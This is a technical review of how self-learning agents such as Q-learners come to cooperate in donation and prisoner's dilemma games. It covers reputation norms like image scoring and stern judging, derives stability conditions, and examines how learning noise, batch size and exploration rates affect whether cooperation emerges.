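# Cooperation among self-learning agents and the effect of reputation signals

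## Social dilemmas, learning agents and reputation

Research on cooperation among self-learning agents examines how agents that learn only from their own experience come to help one another when each would get a larger reward by refusing. These agents are computer programs that try actions, receive rewards, and shift toward the actions that have brought the largest rewards. The research draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of trial-and-error learning, and on evolutionary game theory, which uses simple games to explain how cooperation survives among animals and people. Much of the work concerns reputation. If an agent can see how its partner has treated others, it could in principle learn to help only those who help others, which would give every agent a reason to help.

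A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would do better if all cooperated. Geng, Chen and colleagues argue in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) that such dilemmas now matter for software as well as for people, because people increasingly delegate decisions to autonomous programs that must deal with one another.

### The donation game

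Most of the experiments use a two-player dilemma called the donation game. The donor can cooperate by paying a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor defects, neither player gains or loses anything. When both players act as donor and recipient at once, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018, *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*). With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent's payoffs in that version are as follows.

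| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 0 |

In either column, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating. If the partner instead cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 5p − 1 on average and defecting earns 5p, so the gap is still the cost c. A learner that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns will, after enough trials, rate defection higher and choose it. Its partner learns to do the same, and their payoffs fall from 4 points each per round to 0.

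### How a Q-learning agent learns

The most common learner in this research is the Q-learning agent. It keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each combination of a state (what the agent observes) and an action. The Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) let agents observe only whether a partner's reputation was good or bad, so a table of only four Q-values held everything an agent had learned about how to treat others.

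After each round the agent corrects one number by this rule:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Anastassacos and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.01 and the discount factor γ to 0.99. Suppose an agent meets a partner with a good reputation, and its estimate of the value of cooperating in that state is 2. The agent cooperates, the partner defects, and the reward is −1. The next partner has a bad reputation, and the higher of the agent's two estimates for that state is 1. The reward plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01, which is 2.01 below the old estimate. The agent lowers its estimate by one hundredth of that difference, from 2 to 1.9799. If the partner had cooperated, the reward would have been 4 and the estimate would have risen to 2.0299.

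The learning rate sets how much a single round changes the agent's estimate. At 0.1, the rate Geng and colleagues use in their simulations, the same bad round would have lowered the estimate to about 1.80. A high rate speeds up learning, but it also lets a run of bad luck overturn what the agent had learned.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. It matters a great deal for reputation because an agent that helps others to build a good name gives up reward now and is rewarded later by a different agent. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 90% of its full value. With γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.1%, and with γ = 0 only the immediate loss from helping counts.

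The exploration rate ε is the share of moves that the agent makes at random, to keep testing actions it currently rates lower. Anastassacos and colleagues hold ε at 0.1. With two actions, half of the random moves are the favoured action anyway, so the agent departs from it about one time in twenty. Geng and colleagues start ε at 1 in most of their simulations and lower it to 0.01.

Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989, and in 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, it finds the best policy for a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) explains that the proof fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent is part of the others' environment and keeps changing as it learns. A partner that cooperated in early rounds may have learned to defect a thousand rounds later,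 which would make estimates from the early rounds misleading. Anastassacos and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing each agent's stored experience in every episode. There is no general guarantee, so researchers mostly run many simulations and see how the agents end up behaving.

Low exploration can lead learners to cooperate even when defection would give them a higher payoff. Geng and colleagues proved that, at any exploration rate, mutual defection is the only outcome of a one-shot donation game in which each learner's favoured action is its best reply. They also found a second resting point for two identical learners that start with optimistic estimates. It exists when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1. At this point the learners cooperate more often than they defect, because they try defection too rarely to correct their estimates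 of it. Low exploration and optimistic starting values could therefore explain a report that Q-learners cooperated in a plain donation game, so both need checking before the result counts as evidence of anything else.

A deep Q-network replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network that estimates them, so it can handle problems with far too many states to list (*SPOTting the Future*, 2026). An actor-critic learner has a policy that chooses actions (the actor) and a separate estimate of value that guides changes to the policy (the critic) (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

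### Self-learning and social learning

Evolutionary game theorists usually assume instead that agents learn socially, by copying others who earn more. In the model of Santos and colleagues, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and copies that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus its own. The chance of copying is 50% if the two earn the same and 73% if the other earns one point more. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy instead, which continues to introduce new strategies.

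An agent that imitates others needs to know what they earn, and it adopts a complete strategy in one step. A self-learning agent such as a Q-learner knows only its own rewards and builds its strategy gradually, by estimating the value of each action in each state. To learn to help partners with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, it must come to rate cooperation higher in the first case and defection higher in the second, while its partners are still changing their own behaviour.

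Geng and colleagues note that similar equations can describe both processes, one at the scale of a population and the other inside a single agent. They also warn that a mechanism's success under imitation does not show that individuals can learn to sustain cooperation from their own experience. This warning applies to nearly all the classic results on reputation, because they come from models of evolution or imitation.

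### Indirect reciprocity

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond in kind to the other's help or refusal. This is direct reciprocity, and it can't work between strangers who meet only once. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models the alternative, indirect reciprocity, in which a player who helps someone is helped in return by a third party who knows about it.

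In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, each of 100 players had a public score that started at zero, rose by one whenever the player helped and fell by one whenever it refused. Each player's strategy was a threshold k, and the player helped anyone whose score was at least k. In every generation 125 random pairs met, so each player had 2.5 encounters on average and almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. In the run that Nowak and Sigmund show, the threshold k = 0 had displaced every other strategy after 166 generations. Players with that threshold help everyone who has no record yet and refuse anyone with a negative score.

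The benefit of help in that run was a generous ten times its cost, and the result proved fragile in two ways. First, when Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally adopt a random strategy, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players drove out defectors, players who helped everybody then spread among the discriminators by chance, and their indiscriminate help let defectors back in. Second, cooperation declined when a smaller share of the group saw each encounter. With about ten onlookers per encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20 but 18% in groups of 100. Using a simpler version of the model, Nowak and Sigmund showed that cooperation can last only if the probability of knowing a partner's score exceeds c/b, the ratio of the cost of help to its benefit.

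### Social norms in four bits

Most later models replace the running score with two labels, good and bad. They also make the social norm explicit, as the rule that turns an observed act into a new label for the agent who acted. In the simplest general family of norms, the new label depends on the agent's action and its partner's label. Two possible actions and two partner labels give four situations, each of which can lead to a good or bad label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible norms.

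Anastassacos and colleagues write a norm as four binary digits, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and name it by the number the digits represent. Four of the sixteen possible norms appear repeatedly in the literature.

| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
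| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the digits is a convention that varies between authors. In the order that Santos and colleagues use in their work on costly reputation building, image scoring is 1010, and stern judging is 1001 in either order.

A norm determines how acts change labels, while a strategy is an agent's rule for acting on them. An agent that looks only at its partner's label has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with the good (the discriminator), or cooperate only with the bad. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, stress that "good" and "bad" are only labels until behaviour gives them a meaning. Under stern judging, a population that cooperates only with the bad will keep everyone labelled bad and everyone cooperating. Problems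 arise when half of the agents cooperate only with the good and the other half only with the bad.

Image scoring and stern judging assign different reputations to an agent that refuses to help a defector. If an agent in good standing refuses to help a partner who is labelled bad for having refused to help a good agent, it loses its good reputation under image scoring, which treats every refusal as bad. It keeps its good reputation under stern judging, which treats this refusal as the right choice. If the agent had helped the defector instead, it would have stayed good under image scoring and become bad under stern judging.

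This difference changes the payoff from refusing to help a defector. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate that a good label among discriminators under norms of this family is worth exactly one extra benefit b, here 5. Under image scoring, an agent that refuses a defector saves the cost of 1 but loses a label worth 5. It would do better to help, and once agents help defectors, defection carries no penalty. Under stern judging, the refusing agent saves the cost of 1 and keeps its good label, so discriminating gives it the higher payoff.

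Nowak and Sigmund had already noticed that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses to help. Mistakes make this worse. If an agent under image scoring accidentally fails to help, the next discriminator refuses to help it and gets a bad label, and so does whoever refuses that discriminator. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd, who found that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

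Stern judging got its name from Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), who simulated 64 tribes of 64 members in *Stern-Judging*, each tribe with its own norm. Members copied the more successful members of their tribe, and the norm of a tribe that lost a conflict shifted toward the winner's. Stern judging emerged across the benefits and kinds of conflict they tested, although more complicated norms that also took the donor's own reputation into account were available. A decade later, Santos, Santos and Pacheco compared all sixteen four-bit norms in small populations, with b = 5 and c = 1. Stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size, and image scoring generally did worse than the other three norms in the table. These results make stern judging the natural norm to try on self-learning agents, but both studies used social learning, so they don't show that it will work for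 such agents.

### The leading eight, and why defection survives them

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched a larger set of norms, in which the new label depends on the act, the partner's label and the agent's own current label. That makes eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 norms. An agent that acts on both labels has 16 possible strategies, so there are 4,096 pairs of norm and strategy. Many of these are the same pair with the words "good" and "bad" swapped, which leaves 2,080 distinct pairs. Only eight norms, known as the "leading eight", could keep a highly cooperative strategy stable despite errors, meaning that a rare agent with any other strategy would earn less.

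In *The leading eight* (2006), Ohtsuki and Iwasa put the success of these norms down to four qualities: they are nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. The table that Glynatsi and colleagues give makes this concrete. All eight norms agree on five of the eight situations:

- An agent in good standing stays good if it helps a good partner.
- It turns bad if it refuses a good partner.
- It stays good if it refuses a bad one.
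- An agent in bad standing becomes good again by helping a good partner.
- It stays bad if it refuses one.

The norms differ only in how they judge a good agent that helps a bad partner, a bad agent that helps a bad partner, and a bad agent that refuses to help a bad partner. Each of these three cases has two possible values, which gives eight norms. Image scoring is not one of them because it breaks the third rule on the list. The eight include stern judging and simple standing, the only two that ignore the agent's own label and so fit in four bits.

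The search makes the strong assumptions that the population is infinitely large and that everyone always agrees on everyone's label. Glynatsi and colleagues also mention mixed evidence on whether real people accept a justified refusal as justified.

Even where the assumptions hold, a norm from the leading eight does not get rid of defection. Glynatsi and colleagues show that if everyone always defects, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better under any norm. For example, a single agent that starts to cooperate in such a population under stern judging may earn a good label. But the label helps only if enough others already act on it, and here the agent's partners defect against good and bad alike. The agent gets −1 in each round where the others get 0.

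Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all hunt the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others is safer catching a hare alone. With b = 5 and c = 1, each member of a population of discriminators under stern judging earns 4 points per round, while each member of a population of defectors earns 0. Both populations are stable, so stability analysis alone is not enough to predict which of the two a group of learners will reach from a random start.

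### Four influences on a learner

Researchers have tried several ways of steering self-learning agents toward the better outcome. These methods can be grouped by whether they influence the Q-learning rule through the state the agent observes or through the reward it receives.

Reputation as information changes the state the agent observes by adding a label or score for its partner. The agent can then treat partners differently, but the payoffs of the game stay the same. Such a label or score can therefore raise the return to cooperation only indirectly, through partners who respond to it.

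An agent with a self-assessment signal judges its own conduct and adds a bonus or penalty to the reward it receives from the game. Anastassacos and colleagues, for example, reward agents partly for how well their policy would do against a copy of itself. Such an agent may learn to cooperate even where the game's payoffs favour defection, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what a learner with unaltered rewards would do.

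Rewards from others also raise the payoff of cooperating, but another agent has to supply them, and the question then arises why it would.

Punishment lowers the payoff of defecting. In work on indirect reciprocity, "punishment" often means refusing to help a partner with a bad reputation, which saves the refusing agent the cost of helping, c. In costly punishment, by contrast, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's.

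## When cooperation is stable and how learners reach it

Geng and colleagues worked out how much agents must value future rewards, and how often they must see each other's reputations, for cooperation to last. They derived these conditions from a general test of whether a set of policies is stable.

### A test for stability

The test begins with a set of policies, one per agent, that prescribe an action for every observation. Suppose that everyone follows them. For each agent and each observation, one then calculates the expected discounted return from taking a given action now and following the prescribed policy from the next round on:

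Q(o, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected Q(o′, prescribed action at o′)

Here o is the current observation, a is the action and o′ is the next observation. The set of policies is stable if, for every agent and every observation, the prescribed action has a strictly higher return than every alternative.

Geng and colleagues proved that Q-learners whose estimates start close enough to these values will converge to them. If each prescribed action is strictly better, small errors in the estimates do not change which action an agent favours. Its partners therefore keep behaving the same way, so the agent faces the kind of fixed environment in which Q-learning is known to work. If some alternative action has a higher return after even one observation, the learners cannot settle on that set of policies. The same test applies to actor-critic learners. The proofs describe the average course of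 learning, which approximates actual learning well when the learning rate is small.

Evolutionary stability compares a strategy's total payoff with that of a rare mutant, whereas the test for learners compares single actions. A strategy with a high total payoff can therefore fail the test for learners if another action would give a higher payoff in just one situation.

### The cost of a bad name

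Without reputations, only mutual defection is stable in a one-shot donation game. To study the effect of reputations, Geng and colleagues model a population in which random pairs play this game and every agent is labeled good or bad. Each agent knows its own label and sees its partner's with probability q; otherwise it treats the partner as good. The image scoring norm determines the labels.

Suppose that all the agents are discriminators in good standing, and that one of them considers refusing a good partner. Refusing saves c now but gives the agent a bad label. In the next round its new partner sees that label with probability q and refuses to help, which costs the agent b. The agent can help this new partner and become good again, so the damage lasts for one round. Because the loss comes one round later, the agent discounts it by γ. Helping is the better choice if the expected loss, γqb,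 exceeds the saving, c:

γq > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, the product γq must exceed 0.2. The table gives the two returns for an agent with γ = 0.5.

| Chance q that a partner sees the label | Return from helping | Return from refusing once | γ needed for helping to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 6.75 | above 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8.375 | above 0.8 |

An agent that always helps earns 4 points a round, for a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8. When partners see labels 90% of the time, refusing saves 1 point but brings an expected discounted loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. When they see labels only 25% of the time, the expected loss is 0.625, so the agent does better by refusing. If q is 0.2 or less, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make helping the better choice. As γ approaches 1, the condition for cooperation becomes q > c/b, the threshold Nowak and Sigmund found in their evolutionary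 model, but learners that discount the future need to see labels more often than that.

The condition is the same for an agent that already has a bad label. Its expected loss in the current round is qb whatever it does, and helping still costs c and restores a good label, which is worth γqb.

However, the result depends on agents always defecting against partners they see as bad and learning only how to treat good ones. Without this restriction, the discriminator would fail the test, because image scoring also penalises refusing a bad partner. If γq is above c/b, the agent does better to help bad partners as well, and if γq is below c/b, it does better to refuse everyone. The condition therefore determines when agents that must refuse bad partners will learn to help good ones, but it does not make image scoring a stable basis for cooperation among agents that are free to choose.

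Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 such agents with q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The agents initially rated defection above cooperation whatever they observed, but later switched to discriminating. Here γq is about 0.9, far above the threshold of 0.2, so the simulation shows that agents can learn to discriminate under favourable conditions but does not test the threshold. The derivation of the threshold also assumes that everyone starts in good standing and nobody makes random moves, so it leaves out the chains of refusals that mistakes cause under image scoring.

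### Norms that excuse a justified refusal

The leading eight norms need no such restriction. Geng and colleagues let agents choose freely for every combination of their own label and their partner's. When q approaches 1 and exploration is very rare, each norm's cooperative strategy is stable if and only if γ > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor γ must be above 0.2.

The table applies the test to three familiar norms. It shows how much an agent in good standing gains by helping instead of refusing, in a population of discriminators with b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.5 and q = 1. A discriminator is stable only if the gain is positive with a good partner and negative with a bad one.

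| Norm | Gain from helping a good partner | Gain from helping a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Simple standing | +1.5 | −1 |
| Stern judging | +1.5 | −3.5 |

Under all three rules, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and a good label raises it by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Helping a bad partner keeps the agent's label good under image scoring, doesn't affect it under simple standing, and makes it bad under stern judging. Stern judging therefore gives discriminators the strongest incentive to refuse bad partners.

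Geng and colleagues found in simulations that agents could start by always defecting and still reach each of the eight cooperative strategies. They also proved that the values in the test change smoothly as q falls just below 1, so the result does not depend on perfectly visible labels. But they derived no formula for these norms when labels are often hidden. Their model gives each agent a single public label, so two observers who see it can't disagree about whether the agent is good.

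### Comparison with repeated play

Geng and colleagues also applied the test to direct reciprocity, using pairs of agents that meet repeatedly and remember one round. The conditions below hold when exploration is very rare.

| Strategy | When it cooperates | Condition for stability | With b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Only after both players cooperated | γ > c/b | γ > 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both players did the same thing | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25 |
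| Tit-for-tat | After the partner cooperated | Never stable | – |
| Always cooperate | Always | Never stable | – |

Win-stay, lose-shift requires a little more patience than reputation under the leading eight because its punishment is milder. If one player defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The player that defected loses the benefit b in that round but avoids the cost c, so its net loss is b − c. An agent with a bad reputation loses b and must still bear the cost c to regain a good one.

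Grim trigger has the same threshold as the leading eight, but random moves easily destabilize it. At an exploration rate of 0.1, with b = 5 and c = 1, it is stable only if γ lies between about 0.23 and 0.89. The upper limit exists because a patient agent stuck in mutual defection has a reason to try cooperating. Its partner may cooperate at random in the same round, which would bring both back to cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit and is stable at the same exploration rate whenever γ exceeds about 0.32.

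A learner paired with tit-for-tat doesn't learn to play tit-for-tat itself, because the difference in value between helping and refusing is the same after every history. If γ is above c/b, the learner does best by always cooperating, and if γ is below c/b, by always defecting.

### How learners escape mutual defection

Always defecting also passes the test, in repeated play and under every norm discussed above. So a learner that follows the average course of learning will stay in mutual defection if it starts nearby, however patient it is. Stern judging can make cooperation stable and still leave Q-learners defecting, as Anastassacos and colleagues found.

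Actual learning deviates from the average because agents learn from limited samples of experience. In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, each agent collects a batch of B interactions, averages the resulting corrections and then updates its estimates. The random part of each update is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves the fluctuations.

The fluctuations are largest for actions that the agent rarely takes, such as cooperation in a defecting population. For example, in the stag hunt that Geng and colleagues simulated, two players who cooperate get 4 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, while its partner gets 2. With an exploration rate of 0.1, players who favour defection cooperate on 5% of their moves. Against such players, cooperating earns 0.2 points on average and defecting earns 1.05.

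In a batch of 64 rounds, the agent cooperates in only about three. If its partner also cooperates in one of those three, cooperation earns an average of 1.33 points in that batch and looks better than defection. The chance of at least one such match is about 14%. In a batch of 640 rounds, the agent cooperates about 32 times, and the partner would have to match at least nine of those moves for cooperation to look better, which happens in only about two batches in 100,000. A single lucky batch moves the agent's estimates only part of the way, so the agent needs several close together to switch to cooperation.

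Geng and colleagues show that the rate of escape falls exponentially as the batch size B grows. With the payoffs above, a learning rate of 0.1 and rare exploration, the leading term in their formula for a switch from defection to cooperation is e^(−0.625B), so adding ten interactions to the batch would make this switch roughly 500 times rarer. For the reverse switch the term is e^(−40B), so learners that reach cooperation tend to stay there. The rates differ because cooperation is the safer choice in this game. Against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperation earns 2 points on average and defection earns 1.5.

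Their simulations showed the same trend. Learners that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner when batches were smaller. In a separate game played in groups on a network, agents with fewer neighbours, and so fewer interactions per batch, also began to cooperate sooner.

The evidence for reputation is less direct. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection in their image-scoring simulation to the same fluctuations, but they ran it with only one batch size, 64. Their formula for the escape rate covers one learner playing the stag hunt against a copy of itself, so both sides change their behaviour together. In a population of 100 separate learners, an agent that starts to discriminate gains little until enough others do the same, and the formula does not give the time this takes.

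### Earlier evidence that noise helps

Three years earlier, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion about two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents remembered one round and used an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. Barfuss and Meylahn mainly studied how often the agents would learn win-stay, lose-shift, the only stable strategy that reliably returns to cooperation after a mistake.

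Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by giving each learner the exact average outcome of its actions. In the extreme case where learners jumped straight to their best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies led to win-stay, lose-shift. But learners that adjusted gradually reached it from up to 40–50% of random starting values, though that required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1.

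They then let the agents learn from finite batches. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80% of 1,000 simulated pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift. The learning rate was 0.3, at which most noise-free learners had ended up defecting. The shares of pairs playing grim trigger or always defecting rose at first and then fell, which suggests that fluctuations dislodged learners from those strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

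Barfuss and Meylahn, however, found no consistent effect of batch size across the settings they tried. When the learning and exploration rates were 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave high cooperation quickly. Agents that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, while those with large batches needed about 100,000. This comparison does not isolate the effect of batch size, because the agents that updated every round also explored less and had a lower learning rate. Still, it is a reason not to apply the stag-hunt result to every game. Smaller batches can speed up switches out of cooperation as well as into it.

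Exploration involved a similar trade-off. Agents that made 30% of their moves at random rarely sustained cooperation, while those that made 3% at random took longer to reach it. Barfuss and Meylahn noted that no formal theory of these fluctuations existed. Geng and colleagues provide part of such a theory, but their formula for switching rates does not cover the repeated game.

Learners can also leave defection without relying on luck if they start with suitable estimates. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that two players who share one Q-table and remember one round can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. The condition on the discount factor is the same as above, γ > c/(b − c).

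The players learn to cooperate in two steps. Mutual defection earns nothing, so they lower their estimate of its value until cooperation looks better, and they start to cooperate after mutual defection. At first they still defect after mutual cooperation, which leads back to mutual defection. They therefore lower their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation too, until they cooperate in both situations. With b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.6 and no exploration, the proof requires the starting value of cooperating to be between 0 and 3.75 after mutual defection, and between 3.75 and 10 after mutual cooperation. These optimistic starting values lead the players to the strategy, and its actual returns then keep it stable.

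### Cooperation caused by too little exploration

In a one-shot donation game, optimism can produce cooperation without such support if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, had already derived this threshold, with the payoffs written differently, and explained the cycle. While both learners cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns more, so its estimate for defection slowly rises until it overtakes its estimate for cooperation. Both learners then start to defect at nearly the same time, earn little, and quickly lower their estimates for defection. Because they now rarely cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay close to the high values they had when both were cooperating. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate again, and both learners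 return to it.

Neither learner remembers the last round, so neither is rewarding or punishing the other. The cycle depends on a Q-learner correcting its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. With more exploration, the learner updates its two estimates at more similar rates, and above the threshold the cycle disappears.

According to the formula that Geng and colleagues derived, two identical learners with b = 5 and c = 1 would favour this kind of cooperation about 98% of the time at an exploration rate of 0.1, and still 75% of the time at a rate of 0.5. The formula assumes that the learners update after every round, have identical estimates and learn in very small steps.

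Outside these assumptions, the cooperation may not last. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) analysed learners without memory and with ordinary step sizes, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They proved that only mutual defection survives in the long run if the learners keep exploring at a very low rate. Random differences between the two learners build up until one discovers before the other that defection brings a higher reward. Once both have switched to defection, they rarely switch back.

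The wait can be extremely long, especially when the discount factor is high. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.99 and one random move in 100,000, Xu and Zhao still found cooperation late in training when b was at least about four times c and the learning rate was 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.005, b had to be about nine times c. The game with b = 5 and c = 1 falls between these two ratios, so the learning rate could determine whether a researcher sees cooperation in it. In longer runs at the lower rate, the learners eventually defected even when b was 14 times c. The threshold for ε can therefore serve as a warning, but it does not reliably predict what learners will do.

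The same problem arises when agents choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value, instead of making a fixed share of random moves. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found that such agents had long periods of cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that looked stable but were temporary. Earlier mathematical models missed this because they assumed, in effect, that agents update the values of all their actions equally often.

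These findings suggest ways to check whether reputation is responsible for cooperation in an experiment. Researchers can raise the exploration rate, or let agents update their estimates for actions they did not take, using the payoff those actions would have earned. Xu and Zhao proved that with such updates, learners in the one-shot game end up defecting even without exploration.

Starting the agents in defection is a weaker check. Geng and colleagues show that, when exploration is very rare, learners that begin by defecting can still end up in false cooperation if their initial estimate of cooperation's value is higher than the long-run value of mutual defection. Their own image-scoring simulation starts with defection rated above cooperation, which does not fully rule this out. A better control would be to run the same simulation with q = 0. Agents would see no labels and helping could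 not benefit the helper, so any cooperation that remained would have a cause other than the labels.

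## Q-learning agents with public good and bad labels

Anastassacos and colleagues were the first to test whether Q-learners can use a norm that sustains cooperation in evolutionary models. They imposed the norm, stern judging, on a small group of learners, and most of them defected anyway. Later experiments with the same norm produced much more cooperation, but they also changed what the learners could observe or how they credited the help they received. These changes help explain the original failure.

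### Learners under an imposed norm

Anastassacos and colleagues had ten agents play the two-sided donation game in random pairs. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters. After every encounter, a central party gave both players new labels according to stern judging, with an average of one mistake per 1,000 labels. The cost c was 1, the benefit b varied, and they ran each setting with 20 random seeds. They measured cooperation as the agents' average payoff in the second half of training, as a share of the payoff from full cooperation.

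With b = 5, the learners cooperated about as little under stern judging as under a norm that labels everyone bad whatever they do. Evolutionary models predict 70 to 75% cooperation for a group of this size at the same benefit-to-cost ratio. Even with b = 10, the learners reached only about 40%. Most of them ended up ignoring the labels and always defecting.

Anastassacos and colleagues trace the difficulty to two coordination problems. The first is agreeing on what a label means. Stern judging supports both the discriminator strategy and the mirror-image rule of cooperating only with partners labelled bad, but agents that follow different rules defect against each other. If ten agents split evenly between the two rules, each agent shares its rule with only four of its nine possible partners, so cooperation falls to 44%. Even if only one of the ten follows a different rule from the rest, cooperation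 falls to 80%.

The second problem, agreeing on how to assign labels, did not arise in this first experiment because the central party assigned them all.

### Fixed discriminators

To help with the first problem, Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of the learners with agents that always play the discriminator strategy and never learn. These runs lasted 50,000 episodes, with b = 5. Cooperation jumped once fixed agents made up 20% of the group, and the same share was enough in groups of other sizes. The mirror-image rule disappeared. The remaining learners became discriminators rather than unconditional cooperators, because under stern judging an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label.

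A simple calculation gives almost the same threshold. Suppose one learner considers helping a partner in good standing while all the other learners defect. Helping costs 1 and gives the learner a good label in the next round. The label brings a benefit of 5 if the next partner is a fixed discriminator and nothing otherwise. With two fixed agents in a group of ten, the chance of meeting one is 2/9, so the label is worth 0.99 × 2/9 × 5 = 1.1, slightly more than the cost of helping. With one fixed agent, the label is worth 0.55, which is less than the cost.

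An agent gains from helping when the share of discriminators among its partners exceeds c/(γb), which is 20.2% here. If this threshold explains the jump, the jump should occur at about 10% when b = 10 and at about 34% when b = 3. Anastassacos and colleagues varied the share of fixed agents only at b = 5, so their results do not test this prediction.

They repeated the experiment with the norm that labels everyone bad, and fixed agents no longer helped. This shows that the labels mattered, but a discriminator that sees only bad labels refuses everyone, just as a defector does, so the comparison also removes the fixed agents' help.

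### The introspective reward

The second remedy changes the learners' rewards. After each encounter an agent also works out what it would have earned against a copy of itself, and its reward is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. With weight w on the imagined payoff, the reward is

R = (1 − w) × actual payoff + w × payoff against a copy

Suppose that the partner cooperates with probability p, and that the agent takes the same action against its partner and its copy. The two actions then earn:

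- Cooperating: (1 − w)(pb − c) + w(b − c)
- Defecting: (1 − w)pb

Cooperating yields wb − c more than defecting, so it is the better choice whenever w > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, any weight above 0.2 is enough. This difference doesn't depend on the partner's behaviour, p, or on labels. Cooperating is therefore better above this threshold with or without a reputation system, so cooperation among introspective agents is little evidence of what reputation can do.

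Anastassacos and colleagues draw a parallel with evolutionary theory, in which cooperators receive more of the benefits of cooperation if agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Giving the imagined payoff a weight of w has the same average effect as meeting a copy of oneself in a fraction w of encounters.

The paper is inconsistent about the weight α. In the formula, α multiplies the actual payoff, so α = 1 would mean no introspection, but the text describes α as the level of introspection, with α = 1 as the maximum. The best value is also inconsistent, as cooperation peaks at 0.8 in one passage but the optimal level is 0.6 in another. The table shows the weight w that each reading of α implies.

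| α | w according to the formula | w according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The text's reading fits the results better than the formula does. At α = 1 the agents cooperated about half the time, but under the formula they would have been ordinary learners, which hardly cooperated at all in the first experiment. On either reading, w is well above the threshold of 0.2 when α = 0.6.

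Agents that care only about the imagined payoff cooperate just half the time, even though cooperating with a copy earns 4 and defecting earns 0. Anastassacos and colleagues attribute this to noise from too much weight on introspection. A likely source of the noise is how an agent calculates the imagined payoff. It uses its current policy and its own label, and the result need not depend on the action it has just taken against its real partner. If it does not, both actions bring the same average reward at w = 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The threshold c/b shows when a policy of cooperating earns more, but a learner may still fail to find that policy.

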